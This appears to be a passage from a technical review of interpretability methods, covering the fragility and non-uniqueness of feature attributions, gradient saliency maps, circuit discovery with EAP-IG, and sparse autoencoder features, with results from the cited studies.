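Even someone who has settled on Shapley values has to decide what *v*(*S*) means. A network normally can't run on a partly filled form, so the missing fields have to be filled in. One option is to use a single baseline. Another is to draw the missing values from the data without regard to the known ones and average the outputs. A third is to draw them conditional on the known ones. According to Sarpong and Commey, the last two agree only when the inputs are statistically independent.

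The last option can give credit to an input that the network never uses. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the function is *y*², which does not depend on the other input, *x*. In the data, *x* is 5 only in a very rare case in which *y* is also 5. The output in that case differs from the average by about 22.5, and *x* and *y* each get half of the difference, because knowing either one reveals the other. They found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes that used only three of its ten inputs, where the other seven also got non-zero scores. An auditor who took such a score as evidence that the model uses a person's sex, for example, could be wrong.

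The score is reasonable as a measure of how much the value of *x* reveals about the output, but that is a different question. Filling in the fields independently avoids the false credit but can produce impossible cases, such as an 18-year-old with thirty years of employment. The scores then depend on outputs that nobody has reason to care about.

A single baseline at least makes the comparison explicit. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected applicant may want a baseline that matches their form on everything they can't change, such as age. All the credit then goes to fields the applicant can change. That baseline suits the applicant, but a regulator checking whether the bank discriminates by age would need a different one.

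*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreements between attributions of the same type to how the methods fill in missing inputs and how they share out interactions, which are effects that need several inputs at once. In *x*₁² × *x*₂ with the baseline (0, 0), the whole output is an interaction. A method can leave it out and return (0, 0), divide it as Shapley values do, or credit each input with all of it, as resetting one input does. *GRANITE* divides the possible inputs into regions where both sources of disagreement are small. Suppose part of a model is 3*x*₁*x*₂, where *x*₂ is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. Averaged over all cases, *x*₁ has no effect on its own, but where *x*₂ is 1 this part is just 3*x*₁, and the methods agree on it. The approach relies on the function being simple within each region, so a complicated function may need many regions and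 therefore a longer explanation.

### Can scores predict what happens if an input changes?

Many users want attributions to predict how changing an input would affect the output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. They prove that, without further assumptions, inferences like this can be no better than guessing.

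Their theorem treats the inference as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know how the output behaves as one feature moves up to a distance δ from its current value, and has two candidate behaviours in mind, such as rising and falling. The user sees only the attribution and picks one, perhaps with the help of a coin. Specificity is the probability of a correct answer when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Both are worst cases over all the models that behave in that way. For any attribution method that is complete and linear,

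specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5, since it is right half the time whether or not the correct answer is "rising", and always answering "rising" achieves 1 + 0. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients is complete and linear, and so is SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values.

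The first assumption is that the baseline gives some weight to values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image usually does. The second is that the set of possible models includes ones that combine either behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Let the input be 1, the baseline 0 and δ = 0.2. One model is *f*(*x*) = *x*, and the other is 1.5*x* up to *x* = 0.8 and 2 − *x* from there on. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But if the input increases to 1.1, the first model's output rises to 1.1 and the second's falls to 0.9, so the score alone is not enough to predict the direction of the change. Models that behave identically near the input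 can also get different scores. A model that equals *x* near the input but drops to −4 at the baseline gets a score of 5 instead of 1. For a model with many inputs, linearity allows the same construction with a function that depends on just one of them.

The gradient does separate the two models, since it is 1 for one and −1 for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough. The completeness requirement and the distant baseline together tie the score to outputs far from the input.

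Like the complexity results for circuits, this is a worst-case theorem, and training might not produce the models on which the methods fail. But Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the methods also fail outside the worst case. They analysed a simple family of one-input models, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. At *x* = 1, for a range of baselines, a complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign to the true slope for 25% to 50% of the models.

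They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks, took 20 test examples, and moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range to see how the output changed. They then tested whether the attribution could be used to tell if raising or lowering the feature would increase the output more, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, defined as varying more than it does in 80% of cases. On almost all the datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. The networks themselves performed well, with accuracies from 80% to 100% on the seven classification datasets. Gradients and two related local methods did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but were also close to guessing on images. Changing the baseline of integrated gradients from all zeros to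 the minimum of each feature generally helped, but users could not have known that in advance.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to gradients. It starts from the set of functions the model might be, given what the user already knows. An explanation is informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one, where complexity measures how well the functions in the set can fit random labels. If the model might be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is uninformative, because the function can have that slope there and do almost anything elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative once the user knows the function has small gradients and little curvature. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones.

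The result therefore depends heavily on the user's prior knowledge, as it does in other ill-posed problems. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could vouch that their model is simple, or that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. They doubt that current methods alone could meet Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

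### Which output do the scores divide?

A classifier first computes a number for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class *i* = exp(logit *i*) / sum of exp(logit *j*) over all classes *j*.

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this amount can be any function of the input. The shift doesn't change the training loss either, but it adds its own gradient to the gradient of every logit.

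Suppose the logit for "cat" is *x*₁ and the logit for "dog" is 0. The gradient of the cat logit is (1, 0), which assigns all the importance to the first input. Now add 5*x*₂ − *x*₁ to both logits. The cat logit becomes 5*x*₂, with gradient (0, 5), and the dog logit becomes 5*x*₂ − *x*₁. The difference between them is still *x*₁, so the second input has no effect on any probability, but the gradient now assigns it all the importance. Integrated gradients and Shapley values for the cat logit change in the same way.

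*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an image classifier. After the alteration, a heatmap computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image whatever the class, while a heatmap computed from the probabilities did not change. Implementation invariance does not help here unless one first decides what counts as the output, because the two versions are equivalent if the output is the probabilities but not if it is the logits.

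This ambiguity is easy to remove by explaining the probabilities or the difference between two logits, where the shift cancels. It is harder to explain why logit gradients in ordinary networks often highlight the object in the picture, even though training does not determine them. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also happen to encode how likely an image is among images of a class. The gradients looked more structured when they trained networks to strengthen this link, and worse when they weakened it. If they are right, a heatmap that outlines a cat may show what cats look like rather than what the network used to tell cats from dogs.

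### Disagreement in practice

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt to measure how often attribution methods conflict. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods were the gradient, integrated gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs on altered copies) and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values).

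For a network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

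On tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with gradient times input, but methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. One would expect this if the two pairs measure different things. The first pair measures the effect of a small change, and the second measures a contribution relative to a baseline, which is implicitly zero for gradient times input.

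Practitioners had no settled way to deal with this. In a separate survey, 14 respondents said they ran into disagreements at work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no solution, and two proposed measuring how faithful the explanations were. The study's often-quoted finding that 86% had no principled approach refers to the 12 people in the first two groups.

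Later researchers found more sources of conflict. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which examines flood detection from satellite radar images, stresses that a single method can give conflicting results when the user changes the baseline or another setting, and warns that methods that agree can all be wrong. That is a problem for the approach in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which trains networks so that different methods give similar scores. This agreement may be convenient, but it is a property of the new network and doesn't show which scores were right for the old one.

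Choosing another model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of models of different types that make the same prediction. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed in at least one of their three most important features, and 8.0% had none of the three in common. In a study of census data, a person's sex could be among the top three for one model but not for another that predicted the same income bracket. The models may use different information, so this isn't a fault of the attribution method. But the disagreement means one can't infer the reasons for a decision from the decision alone.

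### Asking a narrower question

Based on their theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then querying the model. If an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, the bank can run the network with a higher income. The bank still needs some knowledge of the model, because a finite number of queries could miss a narrow spike in the output, but knowing a limit on how steeply the output can change is enough.

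Suppose the output can change by at most one unit for each unit of input, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 or more as one feature rises by up to 0.05. Any such change affects a stretch of inputs at least 0.01 wide, a fifth of the range. Each random query therefore has at least a one in five chance of finding it, and 11 queries find it with a probability above 90%. The number of queries needed increases steeply when several features change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough for the same reliability. The theorem still holds for complete and linear methods even when the output's steepness is limited in this way.

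Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, propose treating attributions as descriptive statistics. An attribution reduces a complicated function to a few numbers, much as a mean reduces a distribution of incomes to one. People don't ask whether the mean or the median is the correct summary of incomes, because they know roughly what each one conveys. On this view, integrated gradients and Shapley values can both be accurate summaries of the same function.

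A statistic is useful only if its relation to some ordinary question is clear, and Bordt and colleagues argue that for most attributions it isn't. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed quite different definitions of a computable function that turned out to be equivalent, which suggested that they had captured one idea. Attempts to define the importance of an input have diverged instead. Users then draw unsupported conclusions from the scores, such as that an input with a score of zero is irrelevant, or that a model is fair if race gets a score of zero. Where a property can be measured directly, as several notions of fairness can, Bordt and colleagues recommend doing that instead of trying to deduce it from an attribution.

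## Do small changes in the input or the model change the explanation?

Finding a function's slope from its values is a textbook problem that fails Hadamard's stability condition. In *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, Bednarski and Roith (2025) treat it as an inverse problem, with the values as data and the slope as the unknown. They show that a small but rapid ripple in the data can change the slope by any amount.

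Take any smooth function *f*(*x*) and add a ripple to it:

*f*(*x*) + ε sin(*x*/ε²).

The ripple is ε high, but its slope is (1/ε) cos(*x*/ε²), which reaches 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the output changes by at most 0.01 while the slope changes by up to 100. With ε = 0.001, the figures are 0.001 and 1,000. Because a smaller ripple can change the slope more, approximating the output, however closely, is not enough to determine the slope.

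This matters for attributions because many of them are gradients or averages of gradients. Even when software calculates gradients almost exactly, two networks whose outputs never differ by more than 0.01 can have completely different gradients, and a single network's gradient can change completely between nearly identical inputs. With ε = 0.01, the ripple's slope goes from 100 to −100 when *x* increases by about 0.0003.

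### Fragile attributions

Tiny changes in the input can greatly change a real network's gradients. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) moved in small steps between two images that look identical to people. An image classifier labelled every image along the way correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated sharply.

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) is the best-known early study of how small input changes affect explanations. They took 512 photographs that an image classifier labelled correctly and scored the pixels with the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes credit back through the layers relative to a reference input. Then they raised or lowered each pixel at random by 8 units, too little for people to notice. The labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring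 pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

Overlap is a strict measure, since it falls even if the scores only shift between neighbouring pixels. Random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. Changes designed to disrupt the explanation had a much larger effect, and in one example moved the focus from a truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

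Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new explanation in advance. For each of six attribution methods, they altered 100 photographs almost imperceptibly to make each one's map resemble the map for a different photograph. For example, a picture of a dog received a map resembling that of a cat picture. The classifier's label never changed, and its class probabilities typically changed by only about 0.001. They got similar results with three other networks.

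### The role of curvature

A small change in the input can change the explanation, even in a network that only outputs the larger of two numbers. At the input (1, 1.001), the output is 1.001 and the gradient is (0, 1), because only the second number affects the output. At (1.001, 1), the output is still 1.001, but the gradient is (1, 0), which gives all the credit to the first number instead. Many networks contain large numbers of ReLUs, which switch in a similar way because they output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged.

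Dombrowski and colleagues explain the general case with geometry. On a hiking map, a contour line joins points of equal height, and the steepest way up is at right angles to it. Someone walking along the contour stays at the same height, but the uphill direction turns wherever the contour bends. Inputs with the same output form a similar contour in many dimensions, and the gradient is the uphill direction. If the gradient is rescaled to length 1, then

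change in the gradient ≤ greatest curvature × distance along the contour.

On a circular contour with a radius of 0.01, the curvature is 100, and moving about 0.016 along the contour rotates the gradient by 90 degrees. The contours of a ReLU network have sharp corners, where the curvature is infinite. The distance between two inputs can also be much longer along a winding contour than in a straight line, so similar inputs can get very different explanations even if no bend is sharp.

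Ghorbani and colleagues add that images have many pixels, so tiny changes can add up. Suppose one unit in a network sums 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01. If every input rises by 0.001, the sum rises by 0.1, a hundred times as much. This may carry the unit past a bend even though no pixel looks different. The explanations were less fragile for a dataset of much smaller images, as one would expect from this argument.

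### Smoothing as regularisation

The usual remedy is to use the average slope of the rippled function over an interval, here of width 0.1, instead of its slope at one point. The average slope is the difference between the values at the two ends, divided by 0.1. The ripple shifts each of these values by at most 0.01, so it changes the average slope by at most 0.2, whereas it can change the slope at a point by 100. A wider interval gives a more stable answer, but one that may be further from the slope at the point. The width therefore plays the same role as α in Tikhonov regularisation.

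SmoothGrad applies the same idea to networks, averaging over noisy copies of an image instead of over the interval. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. The maps looked cleaner, but the researchers could judge them only by eye, and they conceded that the scattered pixels in the original maps might faithfully describe what the network does. *AdaptGrad* (2024) notes that some noisy copies fall outside the valid range of inputs, so the average partly describes images that cannot exist.

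Dombrowski and colleagues instead round off the corners. They replace each ReLU with the softplus function,

(1/β) log(1 + exp(β*x*)),

which is close to a ReLU when β is large and more gently curved when β is small. Their limit on how fast the gradient can turn is proportional to β. The original network still makes the decision, and only the explanation comes from the rounded version. With β around 1, this largely restored the original maps of manipulated images, and both this method and SmoothGrad made manipulation considerably harder, though not impossible. The two are closely related. For a network with one layer, rounding is equivalent to averaging over a particular kind of noise, while for deeper networks the researchers observed only that the maps look similar.

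Smoothing also changes what the scores measure, from how much each number matters at this exact input (the gradient) to how much it matters on average in the neighbourhood. If the network that outputs the larger of two numbers is built from a ReLU and rounded with β = 1, the scores at (1, 1.001) and (1.001, 1) are both almost exactly (0.5, 0.5), so the explanation is stable. But at (3, 1) the scores are about (0.88, 0.12), although a small change in the second number has no effect on the original network's output there. The second number gets 0.12 because it would be the larger one in about 12% of noisy copies. Someone interested in realistic changes may well prefer the average, but the user has to choose the size of the neighbourhood.

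### Smoothing the network itself

Developers can also train a network to be robust, so that small changes to the input hardly affect its output. For example, they may add noise to the training images or penalise large gradients. For linear models, training with noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularisation. The gradients of robust image classifiers are often much more readable than those of ordinary ones, and tend to highlight the parts of the picture that people would point to.

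Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on the data manifold, the thin surface that photographs occupy among all possible combinations of pixels. Most combinations look like static. Training examples lie on the surface, so they constrain how the model's output changes along it but not how it changes in directions that lead off it.

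For example, a loan form might ask for income twice. The two fields are equal on all real forms, so the formulas *x*₁ + *x*₂ and 11*x*₁ − 9*x*₂ give the same result on all of them, but their gradients are (1, 1) and (11, −9). A penalty on large gradients favours the first formula. Training an image classifier to be robust imposes a similar penalty. The classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell cats from dogs, but it can be less sensitive in other directions without making more errors on real images.

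Srinivas and colleagues tested this by training increasingly robust classifiers. At first, the networks became less sensitive to noise that moved inputs off the surface, while their sensitivity to noise along it stayed roughly constant. Their gradients came to resemble those of an image-generating model, which the researchers used as a stand-in for an ideal classifier. With still more robustness, the networks also lost sensitivity along the surface, their accuracy fell steeply and their gradients became less readable again. The researchers have no rigorous proof that robust training works this way, but the pattern was consistent across several training methods.

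However, these readable gradients do not explain the decisions of a network that a bank or hospital may already be using. The same limitation applies to networks trained to make attribution methods agree.

### Equally accurate models

The form with two income fields also shows that two equally accurate models can receive different explanations. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem to show this more generally. If a function's values are fixed only on the data manifold, a developer can extend it to all other inputs and freely choose its slopes in the directions that lead off the manifold. The developer could therefore change a model's gradient explanations almost at will without changing its decisions on real data.

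Explanations can also change by accident. Training rewards correct outputs but leaves the gradients largely unconstrained, as Srinivas notes in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, so retraining from a different random start may change the gradients. Design choices have similar effects. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) finds that classifiers that use different measures of distance between data points can perform similarly yet have explanations that are not interchangeable. Internal explanations can change too, since the features of a sparse autoencoder can vary with the random seed used to train it.

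### How stable are circuits?

Circuit searches often rely on gradients too. Researchers can measure the exact effect of one connection inside a network by patching in its value from a corrupted input. The language model GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections, so measuring all of them on many inputs is slow. A popular shortcut, EAP-IG, estimates each effect by averaging gradients at points between the original and the corrupted input. It then averages these estimates over a dataset, and the connections with high averages form the circuit.

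In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how much these circuits depend on the data. They used three language models and three tasks: working out who receives something in a story, making a verb agree with its noun, and naming a year later than a given one. For each combination of model and task, they drew 100 datasets from the original by picking examples at random, allowing repeats, and reran the whole search on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

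The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits for the combinations with detailed results. Overlap is the number of connections the two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Task | Model | Resampled data | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Recipient | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
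| Recipient | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

The overlap for resampled data averaged 0.56 overall, which means that two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, and only GPT-2 small on verb agreement meets this threshold. New datasets and paraphrases gave higher averages, 0.79 and 0.80, which the researchers take as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the particular connections.

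Some of this variation involves poor explanations. With resampled data, the Llama circuits for verb agreement gave a different answer from the full model on 75% to 80% of inputs. The circuits for the later-year task did so on only 21% of inputs, but they still varied a great deal.

The search settings also changed the resulting circuit. On the later-year task, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The circuits' answers differed from the model's on almost the same share of inputs, 20% and 19%, but the circuits shared only three connections. One version replaced values with those from corrupted inputs and the other with averages, so the two measured slightly different things.

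The results were far from random, though. When the researchers varied many settings at once for GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits, only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and the most common one appeared in 92% of them. Their overlap measure counts all connections equally, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by less important connections that vary from circuit to circuit.

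### When should an explanation change?

An explanation should change if the network's behaviour does, and Ghorbani and colleagues make this point about their own experiments. The gradient measures the network's sensitivity at a particular input, and it was correct both before and after they altered the image. They attribute the change in the gradient to the network, which is sensitive to different pixels at the two inputs.

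Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, add that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. With two classes, labels picked at random would match half the time. This argument applies less to Dombrowski and colleagues, who kept all the class probabilities nearly constant. But even when a network's outputs are identical, its sensitivity to each input can differ. The network that outputs the larger number gives 1.001 at both (1, 1.001) and (1.001, 1), but it is sensitive to a different input at each point.

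One way to tell a real change from an unstable explanation is to decide what size of change matters and test the network at both inputs. Raising the first number by 0.0005 has no effect at (1, 1.001) but raises the output by 0.0005 at (1.001, 1). The network behaves differently at this scale, so the explanation should change. Raising the first number by 0.1 increases the output by 0.099 at (1, 1.001) and by 0.1 at (1.001, 1). For someone who cares about changes of this size, the network behaves almost identically at both inputs, so an explanation that switches from (0, 1) to (1, 0) is unstable.

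For circuits, a corresponding check measures the exact effects of the disputed connections. Méloux and colleagues measured exact effects in GPT-2 small on two of the tasks. A connection's effect often had a standard deviation across inputs of about half its mean, so some of the variation is real. Estimates from EAP, a simpler relative of EAP-IG, often had a standard deviation larger than the mean, so the approximation also added noise.

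Averaging over more inputs helps with both. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 independent inputs is typically off by about 5%. But when a search keeps only connections above a cut-off, even a small error can change the circuit by adding or removing connections near the cut-off. If the exact effects of those connections are the same on both datasets, to within sampling error, the difference between the circuits comes from the search. Méloux and colleagues therefore caution that instability alone does not prove that several circuits fit equally well, since more data or better estimates might remove some of it.

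## Are the features found inside a network unique?

If features are directions in activation space, the network's outputs alone don't determine which directions they are, because one can often change the coordinates of a hidden layer without changing the output for any input.

Suppose a hidden layer stores a loan applicant's income *h*₁ and debt *h*₂, both relative to the average, and the next layer computes 3*h*₁ − *h*₂. Another network could store the sum *u* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ and the difference *v* = *h*₁ − *h*₂, and compute *u* + 2*v*. The results are always equal, but only the network with *h*₁ and *h*₂ has a neuron for income. The same trick works with any invertible matrix *A*, meaning one whose effect another matrix, *A*⁻¹, can undo. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the weights of two successive layers, then

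(*W*₂*A*⁻¹)(*AW*₁)*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*.

### When single neurons are special

A nonlinear step between the layers rules out most of these changes. Suppose a ReLU replaces negative values with zero in each neuron. For an applicant with *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = −1, the neurons then give (1, 0) and the output is 3. In the other coordinates, the same applicant has *u* = 0 and *v* = 2. The ReLU leaves these values unchanged, so the output is 4 and the two networks no longer compute the same function.

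Godfrey and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of coordinates various nonlinearities allow. ReLU allows only reordering the neurons and rescaling each by a positive factor, for example by doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights. ReLU therefore makes the individual neurons a preferred set of axes, called a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) cautions that a privileged basis only makes features more likely to line up with neurons, and that they often don't.

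No such nonlinearity acts on the residual stream, the running total to which each attention layer and MLP of a language model adds its output. Its coordinates should therefore be arbitrary in theory, but some stand out in practice. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attributed this to Adam, a popular training algorithm that scales its steps separately for each coordinate. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation, since a small language model trained with a simpler algorithm had no special coordinates. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports similar responses along single coordinates in independently trained models, perhaps inherited from the MLP neurons that feed them. Training can thus favour certain axes even when the function the network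 computes does not require them.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

Since neurons often respond to several unrelated things, researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for better directions. An SAE turns an activation vector *x* into a code *f*, a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, and then rebuilds *x* from the code:

*f* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), *x̂* = *Df* + *b*.

Here σ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries to zero. Each column of the dictionary *D* is a direction, and the matching entry of *f* states how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises

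‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*),

where *S* penalises codes that are not sparse and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A common choice for *S* is the sum of absolute values, also called an L1 penalty. A TopK SAE has no penalty but keeps only the *k* largest entries of each code.

Without a preference for sparsity, you could rotate the dictionary, undo the rotation in the code, and get an equally good reconstruction. A rotated dictionary usually needs more active features, in which case sparsity rules it out.

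SAEs are a fast, approximate way of doing dictionary learning. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) state the classical problem as taking a matrix *X*, whose columns are many activation vectors, and finding a dictionary *D* and codes *Y* that minimise ‖*X* − *DY*‖² with at most *k* non-zero entries in each code. This problem is NP-hard. Classical algorithms search for a good code for each vector, while an SAE's encoder produces one in a single quick step.

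### Several codes for one activation

Even with a known dictionary, the code may not be unique. For example, a dictionary in the plane might contain three directions, or atoms: *e*₁ = (1, 0), *e*₂ = (0, 1) and *d* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/√2. The vector (1, 1) equals both *e*₁ + *e*₂ and √2 × *d*. If *e*₁ means "blue", *e*₂ means "square" and *d* means "blue square", then this activation can be explained by two features or by one, and a sparsity criterion would select the single feature.

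The vector (2, 1) isn't a multiple of any single atom, but two codes give it with two atoms each, 2*e*₁ + *e*₂ and *e*₁ + √2 × *d*. An L1 penalty is lower for the code with *d*, because the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 2.41 instead of 3. The loss of a TopK SAE with *k* = 2 is the same for both.

The spark of a dictionary tells us when such ties are impossible. It is the size of the smallest set of atoms that is linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with coefficients that aren't all zero, adds up to zero. If

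spark(*D*) > 2*m*,

then no vector has two different codes with at most *m* atoms each. Subtracting one code from the other would give a combination of at most 2*m* atoms that adds up to zero, and the spark rules this out. In the example, any two atoms are independent but *e*₁ + *e*₂ − √2 × *d* = 0, so the spark is 3. Since 3 is greater than 2 but not greater than 4, the condition guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one atom. The vector (1, 1) has just one such code, but nothing prevents it from having a two-atom code as well.

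In practice the dictionary is unknown too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem under which the data determine both the dictionary and the codes, apart from the order and scale of the atoms. The theorem requires exact reconstruction, dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition and a suitable set of examples. The set in the theorem has *k* × (number of ways to choose *k* atoms)² members, which is 940,800 for 16 atoms with 3 active at a time, but more than 10³⁶⁰ for 16,384 atoms with 64 active, a realistic size for an SAE. Fewer examples may be enough, and Song and colleagues recovered a small dictionary almost perfectly from 50,000. But SAEs trained on language models also have substantial reconstruction errors, so the theorem does not show that their features are unique.

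### Do different runs find the same features?

Researchers can test uniqueness directly by training several SAEs on the same activations with different random starting weights. Each SAE's features come in arbitrary order, so researchers pair them across SAEs to maximise the average cosine similarity.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. Each SAE had about 33,000 features, and both saw identical data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if comparing encoder weights and comparing decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared. When they trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in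 none of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30%.

Some of the unshared features looked meaningful. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was a good predictor of when it would be active. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only one SAE could easily have taken either feature for a basic unit of the model.

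Song and colleagues are more optimistic. With a well-tuned TopK SAE, the average similarity between paired features on Pythia-160M was about 0.80. This is compatible with the 42%, which is the share of features above a strict threshold. They also used half as many features and a different part of the model, and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Average similarity depended heavily on how often features were active, rising from 0.51 for those active on fewer than about 2 in a million tokens to 0.96 for the most common ones.

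### Which features change?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. For each feature, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, but few features were close to it. About half, which they call stable, appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth, which they call unstable, appeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

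The unstable features had little effect on the model. Stable features are active more than twice as often, so Gerasimov and colleagues disabled four times as many unstable ones to make the comparison fair. Disabling the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions of the next token. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. These effects are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable feature could still matter for a rare behaviour.

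The type of SAE makes a large difference, as some of their results for the same layer show.

| Type of SAE | Average active features | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

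The L1 penalty gives the most repeatable features but the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found it more stable than TopK, but TopK was more stable in Song and colleagues' experiments, partly because many features in their L1 version were rarely active. A ranking of methods by stability may therefore not hold in another set-up.

Individual unstable features rarely reappear across runs, but as a group they span similar directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs. They propose that the unstable features from different runs lie in the same region of activation space but along different axes. In a synthetic test, they generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in generic directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the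 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe the same plane about equally well.

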